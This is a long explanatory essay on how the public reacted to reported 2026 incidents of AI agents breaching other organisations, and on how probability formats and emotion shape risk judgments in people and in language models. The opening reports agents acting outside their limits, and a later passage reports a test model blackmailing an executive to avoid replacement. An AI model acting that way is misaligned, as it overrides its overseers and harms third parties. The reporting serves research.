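Two disclosures in July 2026 provided a rougher test. On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed an attack on its systems. OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out, as its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* described that August. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three other organisations during tests, the Anadolu Agency reported. These were real cases of a danger that had been mostly theoretical, and The Argument, an American magazine, had suggested that opinion can move quickly when such cases appear.

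The available polls give an unclear answer on whether it did.

| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 |
| AI is developing too fast (YouGov, then AP-NORC) | 71%, May 2026 | 64%, October 2026 |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity: liberals (YouGov) | 42%, 2023 | 61%, 2026 |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity: conservatives (YouGov) | 45%, 2023 | 44%, 2026 |
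| Angry about AI (Rutgers) | 19%, late 2024 | 30%, August 2026 |

Only the first row compares polls by the same pollster, with the same question, a short time apart, and it shows no real change. The larger increase came earlier, from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. But the question was about AI in daily life, and an attack on a company that most people have never dealt with needn't change anyone's view of that, so the question was unlikely to pick up any new fear of rogue agents. In the second row, YouGov (2026) and the Associated Press-NORC poll in the Los Angeles Times used different samples, so the apparent fall is probably not real.

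The increase among liberals is large, but YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares 2026 with 2023, so the change could have happened at any point in between. Conservatives' worry barely changed, which suggests that politics influenced how people reacted to whatever they heard. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found the increase in anger, but the timing of that increase is uncertain for the same reason. The result still matters for Sandman's model because anger is closer to outrage in the ordinary sense than the worry most pollsters ask about.

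YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll of 18 to 21 September, is the best sign that concern grew. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing concern in Britain too. By the time of the September poll, however, current and former Anthropic employees had warned publicly that AI could kill everyone, and the company's chief executive had called for a slower pace. Polls in September therefore measured the effect of these warnings as well as that of the break-ins.

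Comparing answers to different poll questions could easily mislead readers about how much concern has risen. YouGov (2023) found in April 2023 that 46% of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race, and the Quinnipiac University Poll found in September 2026 that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. Quinnipiac asked whether future AI "could potentially threaten" survival, which is much easier to agree with, and interviewed people by telephone, while YouGov surveys them online.

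Concern about some harms was already too widespread to rise much. A year before the break-ins, Verasight's *Americans are concerned about AI-enabled cyberattacks* found that 85% were at least somewhat concerned. Only 32% were extremely concerned, so repeating the question could still show whether people had become more worried. The September polls suggest that the break-ins hadn't made autonomous agents the public's main fear. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% were more concerned about agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found more worry about misuse by people, although most respondents worried about both.

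It is even harder to establish whether people came to think catastrophe more likely. Most of these questions ask how "concerned" someone is, which could mean how bad the outcome would be, how probable it is, or both. Rethink Priorities avoided this ambiguity in April 2023 by asking 2,444 Americans separately about their worry and the risk of extinction within 10 and 50 years. Asking the same questions just before and just after the disclosures would have shown whether fear and judged probability rose together, but no pollster appears to have done so. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a useful baseline for other attitudes because its second wave ended on 19 July, before most of the news.

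The research firm Public First came closest to asking a probability question when it polled 2,064 Americans for Politico on 13 to 15 September. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The 17% was higher than the average of 12% across the six countries in the survey, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). In an older YouGov survey, 44% of Americans said AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but the wording is too different for comparison.

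If people's estimates had risen, that wouldn't have been a mistake in itself. The break-ins were evidence that agents could act outside their limits, and someone who had thought this impossible had good reason to reconsider. Judging how much to reconsider requires numbers, but the Politico poll recorded answers in words. One person might call a 2% chance of extinction a moderate risk, while another might use the phrase only for 30%.

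## Number formats that make feelings follow probability

Asking people for a number instead of a phrase such as "moderate risk" would show how likely they think a catastrophe is. But when people are given a number, it can be clear and still arouse no feeling, so researchers, mostly in medicine, have tested many ways of writing and drawing probabilities.

If a format made feelings follow probability, readers would worry much more about a 10% chance of some harm than about a 1% chance. Most studies test only whether a format changes how much people worry about one fixed chance, which is easier to achieve. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, collected about 465 findings from health research. Only 14 concern whether people can tell different probabilities apart, and none of those compares one number format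 with another. So there is good evidence that formats can raise or lower worry, but very little that they make worry follow the probability.

### Why a bare probability carries little feeling

The psychologist Christopher Hsee, co-author of the kiss experiment, argued that a quantity affects people's judgments only if they can tell whether it is good or bad. He called this property evaluability. A resident who hears that the town's gas tank has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking each year can't tell whether the figure should alarm her unless she knows what is normal for such tanks. She needs no comparison to know that a cloud of toxic gas is bad, so her feeling comes from the thought of the cloud. This could explain why people in the insurance study paid about the same to cover very different risks.

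A comparison can give a number emotional force and still lead people to the wrong choice. Some people rate the attractiveness of a gamble with a chance of winning $9 and no possible loss. Others rate the same gamble, except that they lose 5 cents if they don't win. The second gamble is plainly worse, but on average people rate it higher. UXmatters' *The Impact Number Formats Have on Judgment and Decision Making* (2011) explains that $9 means little until there is a 5-cent loss to compare it with. Peters, Fennema and Tiede (2018), in *The loss‐bet paradox*, found that even accountants and actuaries make this mistake.

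According to *Beyond Fracture Probability*, patients often consider a 20% chance of breaking a bone low or intermediate, although doctors consider it high. The number 20 looks low on a scale from 0 to 100. A patient would need to know the usual risk for someone her age to see why her doctor is concerned.

### Percentages and counts

A frequency format states a probability as a count, such as 20 out of 100 instead of 20%. The best-known evidence that counts arouse more feeling comes from *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication* (Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor, 2000). Forensic psychologists and psychiatrists judged whether patients leaving a mental hospital would harm someone within six months. One survey went to all 1,487 members of a professional academy, and 28% replied. The clinicians judged a patient to be much more dangerous when they read a count such as "2 out of 10" than when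 they read "20%".

Clinicians were also more likely to say they would keep a patient in hospital if they read that 20 out of 100 similar patients would be violent than if they read that the patient had a 20% chance of being violent. The marketing firm Turtl reports that twice as many refused to discharge the patient, but a marketing blog is a weak source for the exact ratio.

Slovic and colleagues attribute the difference to frightening images. In their account, people who read "20 out of 100" picture twenty violent people, while those who read "20%" think of one patient who will probably harm nobody. If this is right, a vivid account of the violence should have a similar effect. Monahan, Heilbrun and colleagues (2002), in *Communicating violence risk*, tested both counts and vivid descriptions with 226 clinical psychologists. Each made the psychologists more cautious, but only those who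 worked in forensic facilities. An effect that appears in one subgroup could easily be chance, and if it is real, the original finding doesn't extend to clinicians in general.

The format also affected the estimates themselves. Clinicians gave lower estimates when they answered with a count instead of a probability, and when the answer scale had finer divisions among small chances. An expert who switches from probabilities to counts may therefore report a smaller risk but alarm the reader more.

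Laypeople seem less affected by the difference between counts and percentages. In their review, Ancker and colleagues describe five reasonably credible comparisons of percentages with counts per 100 or 1,000, and neither format reliably made the event seem more likely in any of them. Their summary table also lists feelings as unchanged, but this goes beyond the evidence they describe, because the five studies didn't measure worry. The review left out studies of professionals, so it doesn't contradict the results for clinicians. *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects* reports newer experiments in which counts made drug side effects seem more likely than percentages did in three of four scenarios. However, participants could answer only in whole percentages, and two of the stated chances were 0.1% and 0.01%.

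The evidence is much stronger for the "1 in X" format. People tend to find a 1 in 50 chance more likely and more worrying than a 2% chance. The 2025 review lists 16 findings that showed this effect and six that did not. Perhaps the effect occurs because readers can easily imagine being the one person affected.

The "1 in X" format has a serious drawback, because a bigger X means a smaller risk. Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker (2025), in *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review*, point out that the format makes it harder to pick the larger of two probabilities. In *From numerical to empathy*, it also led people to overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones. The experiments on shocks and side effects found the same flattening, but here the wording causes it. If the result holds up, the format that most reliably raises worry about small risks also makes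 people less sensitive to the difference between small and large ones.

### Neglecting the denominator

Counts leave the communicator free to choose the size of the group, which can change how risky something seems. Yamagishi (1997), in *When a 12.86% mortality is more dangerous than 24.14%*, asked people to rate how risky 11 causes of death were, with deaths given either per 100 people or per 10,000. *How to make a risk seem riskier* reports that the ratings were consistently higher with the larger group. People even rated cancer as riskier when it killed 1,286 out of 10,000 than when it killed 24.14 out of 100, although the second rate is 1.9 times as high. They apparently reacted to the number of deaths and gave too little weight to the size of the group, an error called denominator neglect.

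This comparison is extreme and may exaggerate the problem, because the smaller group's number was 0.14 of a dead person, which nobody can picture. Later results are also less consistent. The 2025 review describes five findings on other changes of denominator, and only one showed a difference in how likely an event seemed. Another experiment found that larger grids of figures increased worry about two rare side effects but not about two more common ones.

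Still, counts can strengthen readers' feelings about a risk without making their estimates of it more accurate. A campaigner who writes "1,286 deaths in 10,000" and an official who writes "about 13 in 100" are stating the same risk, but if Yamagishi is right, the campaigner's readers will be more frightened.

Counts do help with some calculations. Suppose a sensor on the town's tank is meant to detect small leaks. In 10,000 days there are 10 leaks. The sensor sounds for 9 of them, but also sounds by mistake on 100 other days, so 9 of its 109 alarms, or about 8%, are real. Now suppose a resident is told instead that leaks occur on 0.1% of days, and that the sensor detects 90% of them and sounds on 1% of days without a leak. The resident has to do harder arithmetic, and may well assume that most alarms are real.

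Researchers call such sets of counts natural frequencies. *Beyond Fracture Probability* reports that doctors interpret test results far better with them, but *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* describes an experiment in which natural frequencies helped only one of four groups. The other three did equally badly in both formats.

Using the same denominator for every risk is a simple precaution. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, found moderate to strong evidence that people calculate more accurately with rates when the denominators match. The town could describe the yearly chance of a leak as 1 in 10,000 and that of a fatal crash as 1,000 in 10,000. If it wrote the second as 1 in 10, both figures would begin with a 1, and the reader would have to divide to see how different the risks are.

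### People who are good with numbers

Numeracy is the ability to understand and use numbers, including probabilities. Peters, Västfjäll and colleagues (2006), in *Numeracy and decision making*, argued that numerate people are less influenced by wording because they can convert one format into another. In one of their four studies, participants rated students whose exam results appeared as either the percentage correct or the percentage incorrect, and the format influenced less numerate participants more. In another, less numerate participants were more often drawn to a bowl with many red beans when a smaller bowl offered better odds, which is like preferring a 9 in 100 chance to a 1 in 10 chance. According to the British Psychological Society, differences in general intelligence didn't explain these results.

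Numerate people also react emotionally to numbers. In the gamble with the 5-cent loss, they were more likely than less numerate people to overrate the worse bet. Peters and her co-workers think that numerate people habitually compare numbers and draw feelings from the comparison. Comparing $9 with 5 cents makes the $9 feel good, a feeling people miss if they don't make the comparison. An audience of engineers might therefore see at once that 20% and 20 out of 100 are equal, but react strongly if a speaker adds that the figure is four times the industry average.

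Zhu and Feldman repeated all four studies with 860 Americans and mostly confirmed the results. When they divided people into a more and a less numerate group, as the original paper had, the results for exam scores, bowls and gambles held up. But they couldn't establish that numeracy changes how people react to counts as opposed to percentages, which is the result most relevant to frequency formats. For this reason, FORRT's *Numeracy and Decision Making* classes the overall outcome as mixed. The link did appear when Zhu and Feldman used each person's full numeracy score, in an analysis that Chambers (2023) describes as exploratory in *Assessing the replicability of specific links between numeracy and decision-making*. Full scores preserve information that dividing people into two groups discards, so the link may well be real, but it needs confirming in a planned test.

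### Icon arrays

An icon array is a grid of small figures in which the affected share is coloured. For a 4% chance, 4 figures out of 100 might be red and 96 white. Mirta Galesic, Rocio Garcia-Retamero and their co-workers have promoted these grids as an aid for people with low numeracy, since a reader can see the proportion without calculating it. The grid also shows the people who escape harm, whom a reader of "4 in 100" has to imagine.

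Seeing the 96 people who are unaffected often makes the risk look smaller. In an experiment by Galesic and her colleagues, a probability seemed lower when shown as an icon array than as numbers. Of the twelve findings on this comparison in the 2025 review, seven showed lower perceived probability or worry with the icon array, and five showed no difference. The review calls this strong evidence, but that seems too strong. Adding an icon array to a statement such as "4 in 100", instead of replacing the statement, usually changed neither perceived probability nor worry.

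Removing the white figures, so that only a row of four red ones remains, makes a 4% chance look larger than either the full grid or the number does. It is less clear whether this also makes people more worried, because one study found that it increased fear and others found no effect on feelings. Flynn and Li's *How perceptions of low probability risk are influenced* summarises research in which people judged small risks more accurately when the number harmed and the number at risk both appeared as text or both as pictures. A drawing of four victims above a caption that mentions a hundred people mixes the two forms.

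*Too Worried to Judge* comes closer than most of this research to testing whether feelings follow probability, because it compared two diseases with different probabilities. People who saw icons found the information easier to understand than people who saw written frequencies, and they were better at telling the two probabilities apart.

| Average rating | Breast cancer | Hypertension |
|---|---|---|
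| Probability, with icons | 3.89 | 5.20 |
| Probability, with written frequencies | 4.39 | 4.86 |
| Worry, with icons | 5.24 | 4.99 |
| Worry, with written frequencies | 5.04 | 4.67 |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically reliable. The icons corrected people's beliefs about probability but left their feelings much the same. People who saw them judged hypertension to be clearly more probable than breast cancer, but were no more worried about it. They also thought breast cancer was much more severe, and their worry seems to have followed severity. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since a worse disease can deserve more worry at a lower probability.

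Benefits for people with weaker skills are also hard to find. *Presenting decision-relevant numerical information to Dutch women aged 50–70* compared five ways of presenting treatment risks to women with low and high health literacy, the ability to understand and use health information. Women who saw the probabilities as pictures gave hormone treatment a lower risk rating than women who saw no probabilities (6.44 against 7.34). The format made no reliable difference to how women felt or which treatment they would choose. Women with low health literacy felt somewhat worse than the others in every format.

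### Comparison scales

If a bare probability is hard to evaluate, listing the chances of more familiar events beside it should help. But the review found moderate evidence that such comparisons usually don't change how likely an event seems or how much it worries people. This may be weaker evidence against evaluability than it seems, because a useful comparison should make a small risk less worrying and a large one more worrying. A study that tests only one probability, or averages over several, could miss both effects.

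One result suggests that comparisons steady people's feelings. Patients worried more about a drug's side effects if they read about its benefits first, but this effect disappeared when the text also gave the chances of other events.

The scale used for the comparisons also matters. On an ordinary line from 0 to 100%, a 1 in 1,000 chance looks almost like zero. On a logarithmic line, where each step multiplies the chance by ten, it lies halfway between one in a million and certainty. People who saw a risk on a logarithmic line marked with comparison risks thought it was larger and worried more than people who saw it written as "1 in X". Researchers haven't separated the effect of the line from that of the comparisons, but the line may simply make small risks look big.

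Comparing a risk with its earlier level is even more likely to mislead. If the tank's chance of leaking rose from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, a newspaper could truthfully report that the danger had doubled. Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker note that relative differences influence how effective people think a treatment is more than absolute before-and-after figures do, but that people calculate more accurately from the absolute figures.

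### Words for probabilities

Many communicators avoid the problem by using words such as "rare" or "likely". The European Commission recommends standard words for drug side effects, and "common" means a chance between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. Patients think a side effect is more likely, and worry about it more, when it is called "common" than when it is described with those numbers. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) reached the same conclusion about perceived probability from ten randomised trials. A drug company that replaces numbers with the official words to reassure people will probably frighten them more.

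Words also make risks harder to tell apart. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, gave 1,202 people probabilities as words, as numbers or as both. People who saw numbers, with or without words, interpreted the probabilities more as intended and distinguished better between low and high ones. Most format studies don't measure this ability to distinguish probabilities. This study measured it directly, but it tested what people understood, not how they felt.

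Words for probability convey advice. A speaker could describe the same probability by saying "there is a small chance that the tank will leak" or "the tank is unlikely to leak", but the first suggests doing something about it and the second suggests leaving it alone. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that verbal probabilities communicate an implied recommendation more clearly than the probability itself, while numbers communicate the probability more clearly than a recommendation. Dhami and Mandel, in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, add that attaching a numerical range to a word doesn't remove its vagueness. An official who wants to recommend a precaution would do better to give the number and then recommend the precaution openly.

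### One risk in four formats

Suppose a medicine causes a severe allergic reaction in one patient in a thousand. Its leaflet could state this in any of these ways.

| Format | What the patient sees | Likely reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 0.1% | The least worry |
| 1 in X | 1 in 1,000 | More worry, perhaps because the patient pictures the one person affected |
| Icon array | One red figure among 999 white ones | As much worry as "1 in 1,000", or less |
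| Word | "Rare" | Probably more worry than 0.1%, but with large differences between patients |

The first two predictions rest partly on *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, which tested chances as small as 1 in 10,000. Risks seemed lowest when written as percentages, followed by "x out of 100", "x out of 1,000" and "1 in x". People's answers also varied least with percentages. The last two formats use the same numbers for a risk of exactly 1 in 1,000, so that risk should seem about as large in either one.

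The leaflet could also say "10 in 10,000". Denominator neglect predicts that this would worry patients more, but results since 1997 have been mixed, so the prediction is weak. Or the leaflet could say that 999 out of 1,000 patients have no reaction. In the COVID-19 study, people preferred seeing the number of survivors and seemed less concerned when they did, but they may also have understood the numbers less well. The study recommends stating the number of deaths and then adding the number of survivors once. It also suggests combining a percentage with a count that has a large denominator, because the percentage tends to make a risk look small and the count tends to make it look large.

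That advice is sensible for a leaflet with many readers, but it doesn't establish how worried a reader should be. "1 in 1,000" might prompt a patient who ignores side effects to learn the symptoms of an allergic reaction, but it might also lead an already frightened patient to refuse a medicine she needs. Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker conclude that no format is best for every purpose, so a communicator has to decide what a message is for before choosing a format.

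Changing how likely a risk seems also doesn't necessarily change how people act. For health behaviour and intentions, the review found moderate or strong evidence for only three techniques: the "1 in X" format, stories about individual patients, and framing outcomes as gains or losses. None of these gives the reader more information about how likely the harm is.

### Risks that have no frequency

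Nearly all of this research comes from medicine, where someone has usually counted the cases. A count also makes clear which group it describes. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for writers of patient materials, recommends statements such as "every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes". It criticises "the chance of developing diabetes is 10%" because a reader can't tell whose chance that is.

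The guide's advice doesn't work for an event that can happen only once, such as a particular war or a catastrophe caused by AI. An expert who gives such an event a 10% chance is reporting a degree of belief, not a count. Writing "in 10 out of 100 possible futures", or drawing a grid of 100 squares with ten in red, might well make the risk easier for readers to imagine. But they might also mistake the grid for a record of past events and trust the estimate more than the expert does.

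## Whether language models show the same patterns

People can now ask a language model how worried to be about a hazard. Language models are trained on vast amounts of human writing to predict what text comes next. Because that writing is full of people's fears, the models might have picked up the tendencies that psychologists have found in people. Researchers have looked for these tendencies in three ways. Some search inside a model for a pattern that represents fear and check whether it strengthens as a described danger grows. Others ask a model how good or bad an outcome would feel and compare its answer with the size of the outcome. Others put a model in an emotional context and record what it chooses. These experiments measure only activity inside the model or the text it produces, so they do not require models to feel anything.

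In the models studied so far, the fear pattern strengthens with danger, but nobody seems to have checked whether it follows probability or severity. When a model judges one outcome at a time, the feelings it states barely change with the outcome's size. Emotional contexts change choices greatly in some experiments and hardly at all in others. Findings about people are a poor guide to these patterns in models. In *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* (2024), Park, Schoenegger and Zhu report running 14 of the Many Labs 2 studies on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. They could analyse eight, and the model reproduced the original result in only three.

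### The "afraid" vector

At each word, a language model computes thousands of numbers, called activations, which it uses to work out what to write next. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns of activations that correspond to emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write 12 stories on each of 100 topics for each of 171 emotion words. To find the pattern for "afraid", they averaged the activations over the stories about frightened characters and subtracted the average for all the emotions. They then removed the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral text. The result is the "afraid" vector, a direction in which the activations move when a text involves fear.

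To check whether a vector like this merely detects alarming words, the researchers changed only the number in the message "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" and measured the vector just before the model began its reply. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that "afraid" became steadily more active as the dose rose to life-threatening levels, while "calm" became less active. Since the wording stayed the same, the model must have been using the meaning of the number.

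This is good evidence that the pattern grows with danger, but a larger dose of Tylenol makes liver damage both more likely and more severe. A vector that tracked only severity would rise with the dose, and so would one that tracked expected harm. Separating them would require varying the probability while keeping the illness the same, for example by changing "my doctor says there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that my liver is failing" to "a 1 in 2 chance". If "afraid" were equally active at both odds, the model's internal pattern would show something like the probability neglect seen in people's heart rates as they waited for a shock.

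It is also unclear whose fear the vector represents. Sofroniew and colleagues say that the vectors reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that point, and don't by themselves track any one character's state. The vector could be active because the user ought to be frightened, or because a worried reply is likely next.

Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model that anyone can download. Hong followed four emotions in each of six messages containing a number, and 19 of the 24 trends went in the expected direction. "Afraid" again rose with the Tylenol dose, so the result isn't peculiar to Claude. But Hong's measure, a rank correlation, shows only whether the vector tends to rise with the number. The doses ranged from 500 mg, an ordinary amount, to 8,000 mg, about twice the usual daily maximum for adults. A model that tracked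 danger should react little to a rise from 500 to 1,000 mg and strongly to a rise from 4,000 to 8,000 mg. On the Tylenol message, a model that simply treated bigger numbers as scarier would score just as well.

### Rating outcomes alone or together

Asking a model about feelings allows a more direct comparison with the experiments on people. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked ten models how they would feel about winning or losing between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). When each amount came in a separate conversation, the ratings depended surprisingly little on the amount. Google's Gemini 3 Flash rated gains of up to £2 at about 38 on average, and gains of £6 or more at about 50.

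Marks and Vollberg fitted a power curve to the ratings, like the one Slovic applied to deaths. An exponent of 1 means that ratings rise in proportion to the amount, and an exponent of 0 means that the amount has no effect. The nine models trained as assistants had exponents from 0.01 to 0.37. At 0.37, a £12 gain gets about 4.5 times the rating of a 20p gain, although it is 60 times as much money. At 0.01, the two ratings differ by only 4%. The tenth model, trained only to predict text, had an exponent of about 0.07, so assistant training probably isn't the cause of the low exponents.

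Two models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, also rated the amounts with their earlier ratings shown, and then rated all the amounts together in one list. The exponents determine the values in the last column of the table.

| How the models saw the amounts | Exponent | Rating of £12 compared with £0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| One per conversation | 0.16–0.20 | About 2 times as strong |
| One at a time, with earlier ratings in view | 0.34–0.56 | 4 to 10 times |
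| All in one list | 0.87–0.98 | 35 to 55 times |

This fits Hsee's idea that a quantity affects judgment only when there is something to compare it with. But a model that sees a list of amounts can use arithmetic to convert pounds into rating points, so the nearly proportional ratings in the last row may not reflect anything like a better-adjusted feeling.

The models may also differ from people less than the exponents indicate. The usual human estimate, 0.88, comes from choices rather than ratings of feelings. People who rate a series of amounts in a laboratory also remember their previous answers, so the middle row is the fairer comparison.

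Contrary to the usual picture of fear, eight of the nine assistants rated gains more strongly than equal losses when they judged amounts one at a time. Gemini 3 Flash rated losses of £6 or more at only about −26. This asymmetry mostly disappeared when the two models in the table could compare amounts, but the ratings never showed the strong aversion to losses that people show in their choices.

The flat ratings had little effect on what the models did. Given a choice between a sure sum and a gamble, five of the nine assistants took the gamble in at least 94% of cases where it was worth more on average, and in at most 10% of cases where it was worth less. A model's own ratings of feeling didn't reliably predict its choices better than the sums of money did. According to the risk-as-feelings hypothesis, feelings often override calculation when the two conflict, but the models' choices mostly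 followed calculation. All the gambles had even odds, so the study provides evidence about insensitivity to size but not about probability neglect.

Two other experiments varied numbers of people instead of money. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) asked models whether to sacrifice some people to save others, at ratios from one life saved for every ten lost to ten saved for every one lost. When the dilemma appeared as text, most models became much more likely to choose the sacrifice as the ratio improved. For one Llama model, the probability rose from 0.1 to 0.6. When the same dilemma appeared as a picture, the ratio often had less effect. The vividness of the pictures seems to have made the models less sensitive to the numbers, but a model that miscounted the people in a picture would produce the same result.

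The other experiment resembles a test of denominator neglect. In *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026), models playing a donation game read how many participants had reported their partner for keeping a donation. More reports changed the models' behaviour, but group size (40 or 1,000 members) had no detectable effect. That isn't clearly an error, because five independent reports of cheating are strong evidence against someone in a group of any size, since most members of a large group will never have dealt with that person. The number of people at risk does matter a great deal when judging a danger from five deaths.

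### Choices in an emotional context

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing probability neglect. The researchers offered Qwen3-4B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, a series of choices between a sure sum and a chance of a larger one. They then used Prelec's formula to estimate a probability weighting function from its choices. Without any emotional prompt, the curve was close to a straight line, which means the model gave each probability about the right weight and, by this measure, did better than most people.

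The researchers then used a persona or a short scene to make the model act afraid. It almost stopped gambling, and the fitted curve became strongly convex, so even a high chance of winning got little weight. For illustration, if α is 1 and β is 3 in Prelec's formula (these aren't estimates for Qwen), the weight is the probability cubed, so a 50% chance counts as 12.5% and a 1% chance as one in a million. Fear seems to have made the model distort probability severely, but in a different way from people. In the experiments on electric shocks and side effects, people gave small chances far too much weight, while a convex curve gives them far too little.

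Part of this difference may come from the task. All the lotteries in this part of the study offered gains, so the curve shows how a "frightened" model treats a chance of winning. It may treat a small chance of harm quite differently. And when a model declines nearly every gamble, researchers can't tell from its choices whether it distorts probabilities or just follows a rule against gambling.

The model may also have been following instructions. In the example of its reasoning that Tak and colleagues give, it works out that the gamble pays more on average, then declines because the user wants it to show fear. An actor could do the same without being confused about the odds. The researchers describe caution under fear as the human pattern, but one of the reviews they cite for this, a 2022 meta-analysis by Bartholomeyczik and co-authors, reportedly found no such effect.

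Tak and colleagues also added a fear pattern directly to the model's activations. This technique, called steering, gives the model no instruction to follow. The effects were smaller and less reliable, but closer to what psychologists expect in people. The model became more cautious but still gambled more often when the gamble was worth more.

Steering has changed more serious choices too. Anthropic tested an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in fictional office scenarios where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, and it did so 22% of the time. Strengthening the "desperate" vector raised the rate, and strengthening "calm" lowered it. Weakening "nervous" also raised the rate, which suggests that something like fear can restrain a model as well as distort its judgment. These experiments show that the patterns can affect behaviour when researchers strengthen or weaken them,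 but not how much they affect it in ordinary use.

The effects of steering can differ between models. Strengthening emotions associated with liking an activity made Claude prefer that activity more. When Hong tried the same procedure on Llama, it made the model prefer such activities slightly less. Hong thinks that positive emotions led Llama to reject unsafe activities more firmly, which lowered the average. However, Llama's preferences moved by at most about 5 points, compared with hundreds for Claude on the same scale, and Hong had to guess several details that the original paper left out.

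### Cheerful pictures and angry scenes

Incidental affect, meaning emotion unrelated to the hazard, is a more realistic worry for chatbot users, since people often raise many topics in one conversation. Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, showed eight GPT models a picture, such as a successful marriage proposal or a losing sports team, and asked what past events it brought to mind. Each model then chose between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that was either good or bad. A good stock paid $10 with 75% probability and lost $10 otherwise, and a bad one had the reverse odds. The good stock earned $5 on average and the bad one lost $5, so buying the stock beat the bond on average only if the chance that it was good was above 80%.

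The models chose the stock 16.8 percentage points more often after seeing pleasant pictures than after unpleasant ones, even though Zheng had told them that the pictures were irrelevant. But their stated probabilities that the stock was good hardly changed and stayed close to the correct values. The effect on choices was weaker in the GPT-5 models than in older ones.

The gap between estimate and choice looks much like the gap between judgment and feeling in people, but the order of the questions explains some of it. The models gave their probabilities last, after they had chosen and seen how the stock performed. When Zheng asked for the probability straight after the picture, the picture influenced that answer too. The models' answers may depend mostly on the most recent text in front of them. Once Zheng controlled for how positive the model's own recollections were, the picture no longer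 had a statistically significant effect on the choice. The picture seems to have affected the choice through the cheerful or gloomy words the model had just written.

In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the card game on which Bechara and Damasio had tested patients with brain damage. They prompted small models to imagine a scene meant to arouse an emotion, without naming the emotion, and then to draw 100 cards. On average, the emotion had no significant effect on the models' play, but in some models and set-ups, anger made them less sensitive to losses or led them to settle on a few decks too early.

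The main experiments concentrated on anger, so they provide little evidence about fear. With 18 runs of each set-up, they could also have missed a small effect. Still, openly asking a model to be afraid nearly eliminated gambling, while an emotional scene that did not name the emotion had very little effect. This contrast with Tak and colleagues suggests that much of the effect of emotional prompts may come from models following instructions, though the two studies also differed in their tasks and emotions.

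Emotional details can have large effects when they are part of the case itself. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), models judged whether to ban a controversial user from a social media platform. Mentioning "sleepless nights and anxiety" completely reversed the judgment of some GPT-4 and Claude models. This detail is evidence that someone suffered as well as an emotional cue, so some change of judgment was reasonable, though a complete reversal seems excessive.

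### Risk, benefit and side effects

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of the affect heuristic in current models. The nearest study is probably *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025), which asked models how risky various activities were, such as taking questionable tax deductions, and how likely they would be to do them. This doesn't measure perceived benefit, because a willingness to do something isn't a judgment of its benefits. Adding benefit ratings wouldn't help much because, as in the Swedish surveys, a varied list of activities could produce an inverse correlation between risk and benefit even if feeling played no part.

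A better test would repeat the experiment in which people read about either the risks or the benefits of a technology, using the materials that Efendić and colleagues have put online. A researcher could give a model the text about nuclear power's good safety record and then ask only how beneficial nuclear power is. Asking each question in a new conversation would rule out answers chosen to be consistent with earlier ones, a problem that complicates the human results. The test should also include invented technologies, because the models' training data may include descriptions of the original experiment.

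This test could show whether a feeling carries the effect from one judgment to the other, which the human experiments left open. If the safety text raised the model's benefit rating, the researcher could check whether the text had also changed the emotion vectors, then cancel that change and ask again. If the rating fell back to its original level, the emotion pattern was probably responsible. If the rating stayed high, the model was linking risk to benefit in some other way. A positive result wouldn't prove that people make these judgments the same way, but nobody can run the same check on a person.

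There also seems to be no published comparison of affect-rich and affect-poor outcomes across a range of probabilities. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It offered recent models gambles for money, game tokens and computer hardware, on behalf of a human user or the model itself. Many of the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, chose the option with the higher average payoff, whatever the prize. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and its choices depended more on what the gamble was for. But every gamble had odds of 50%, and hardware is unlikely to arouse strong feeling. Mikaelson and colleagues say that low probabilities of extreme outcomes still need testing.

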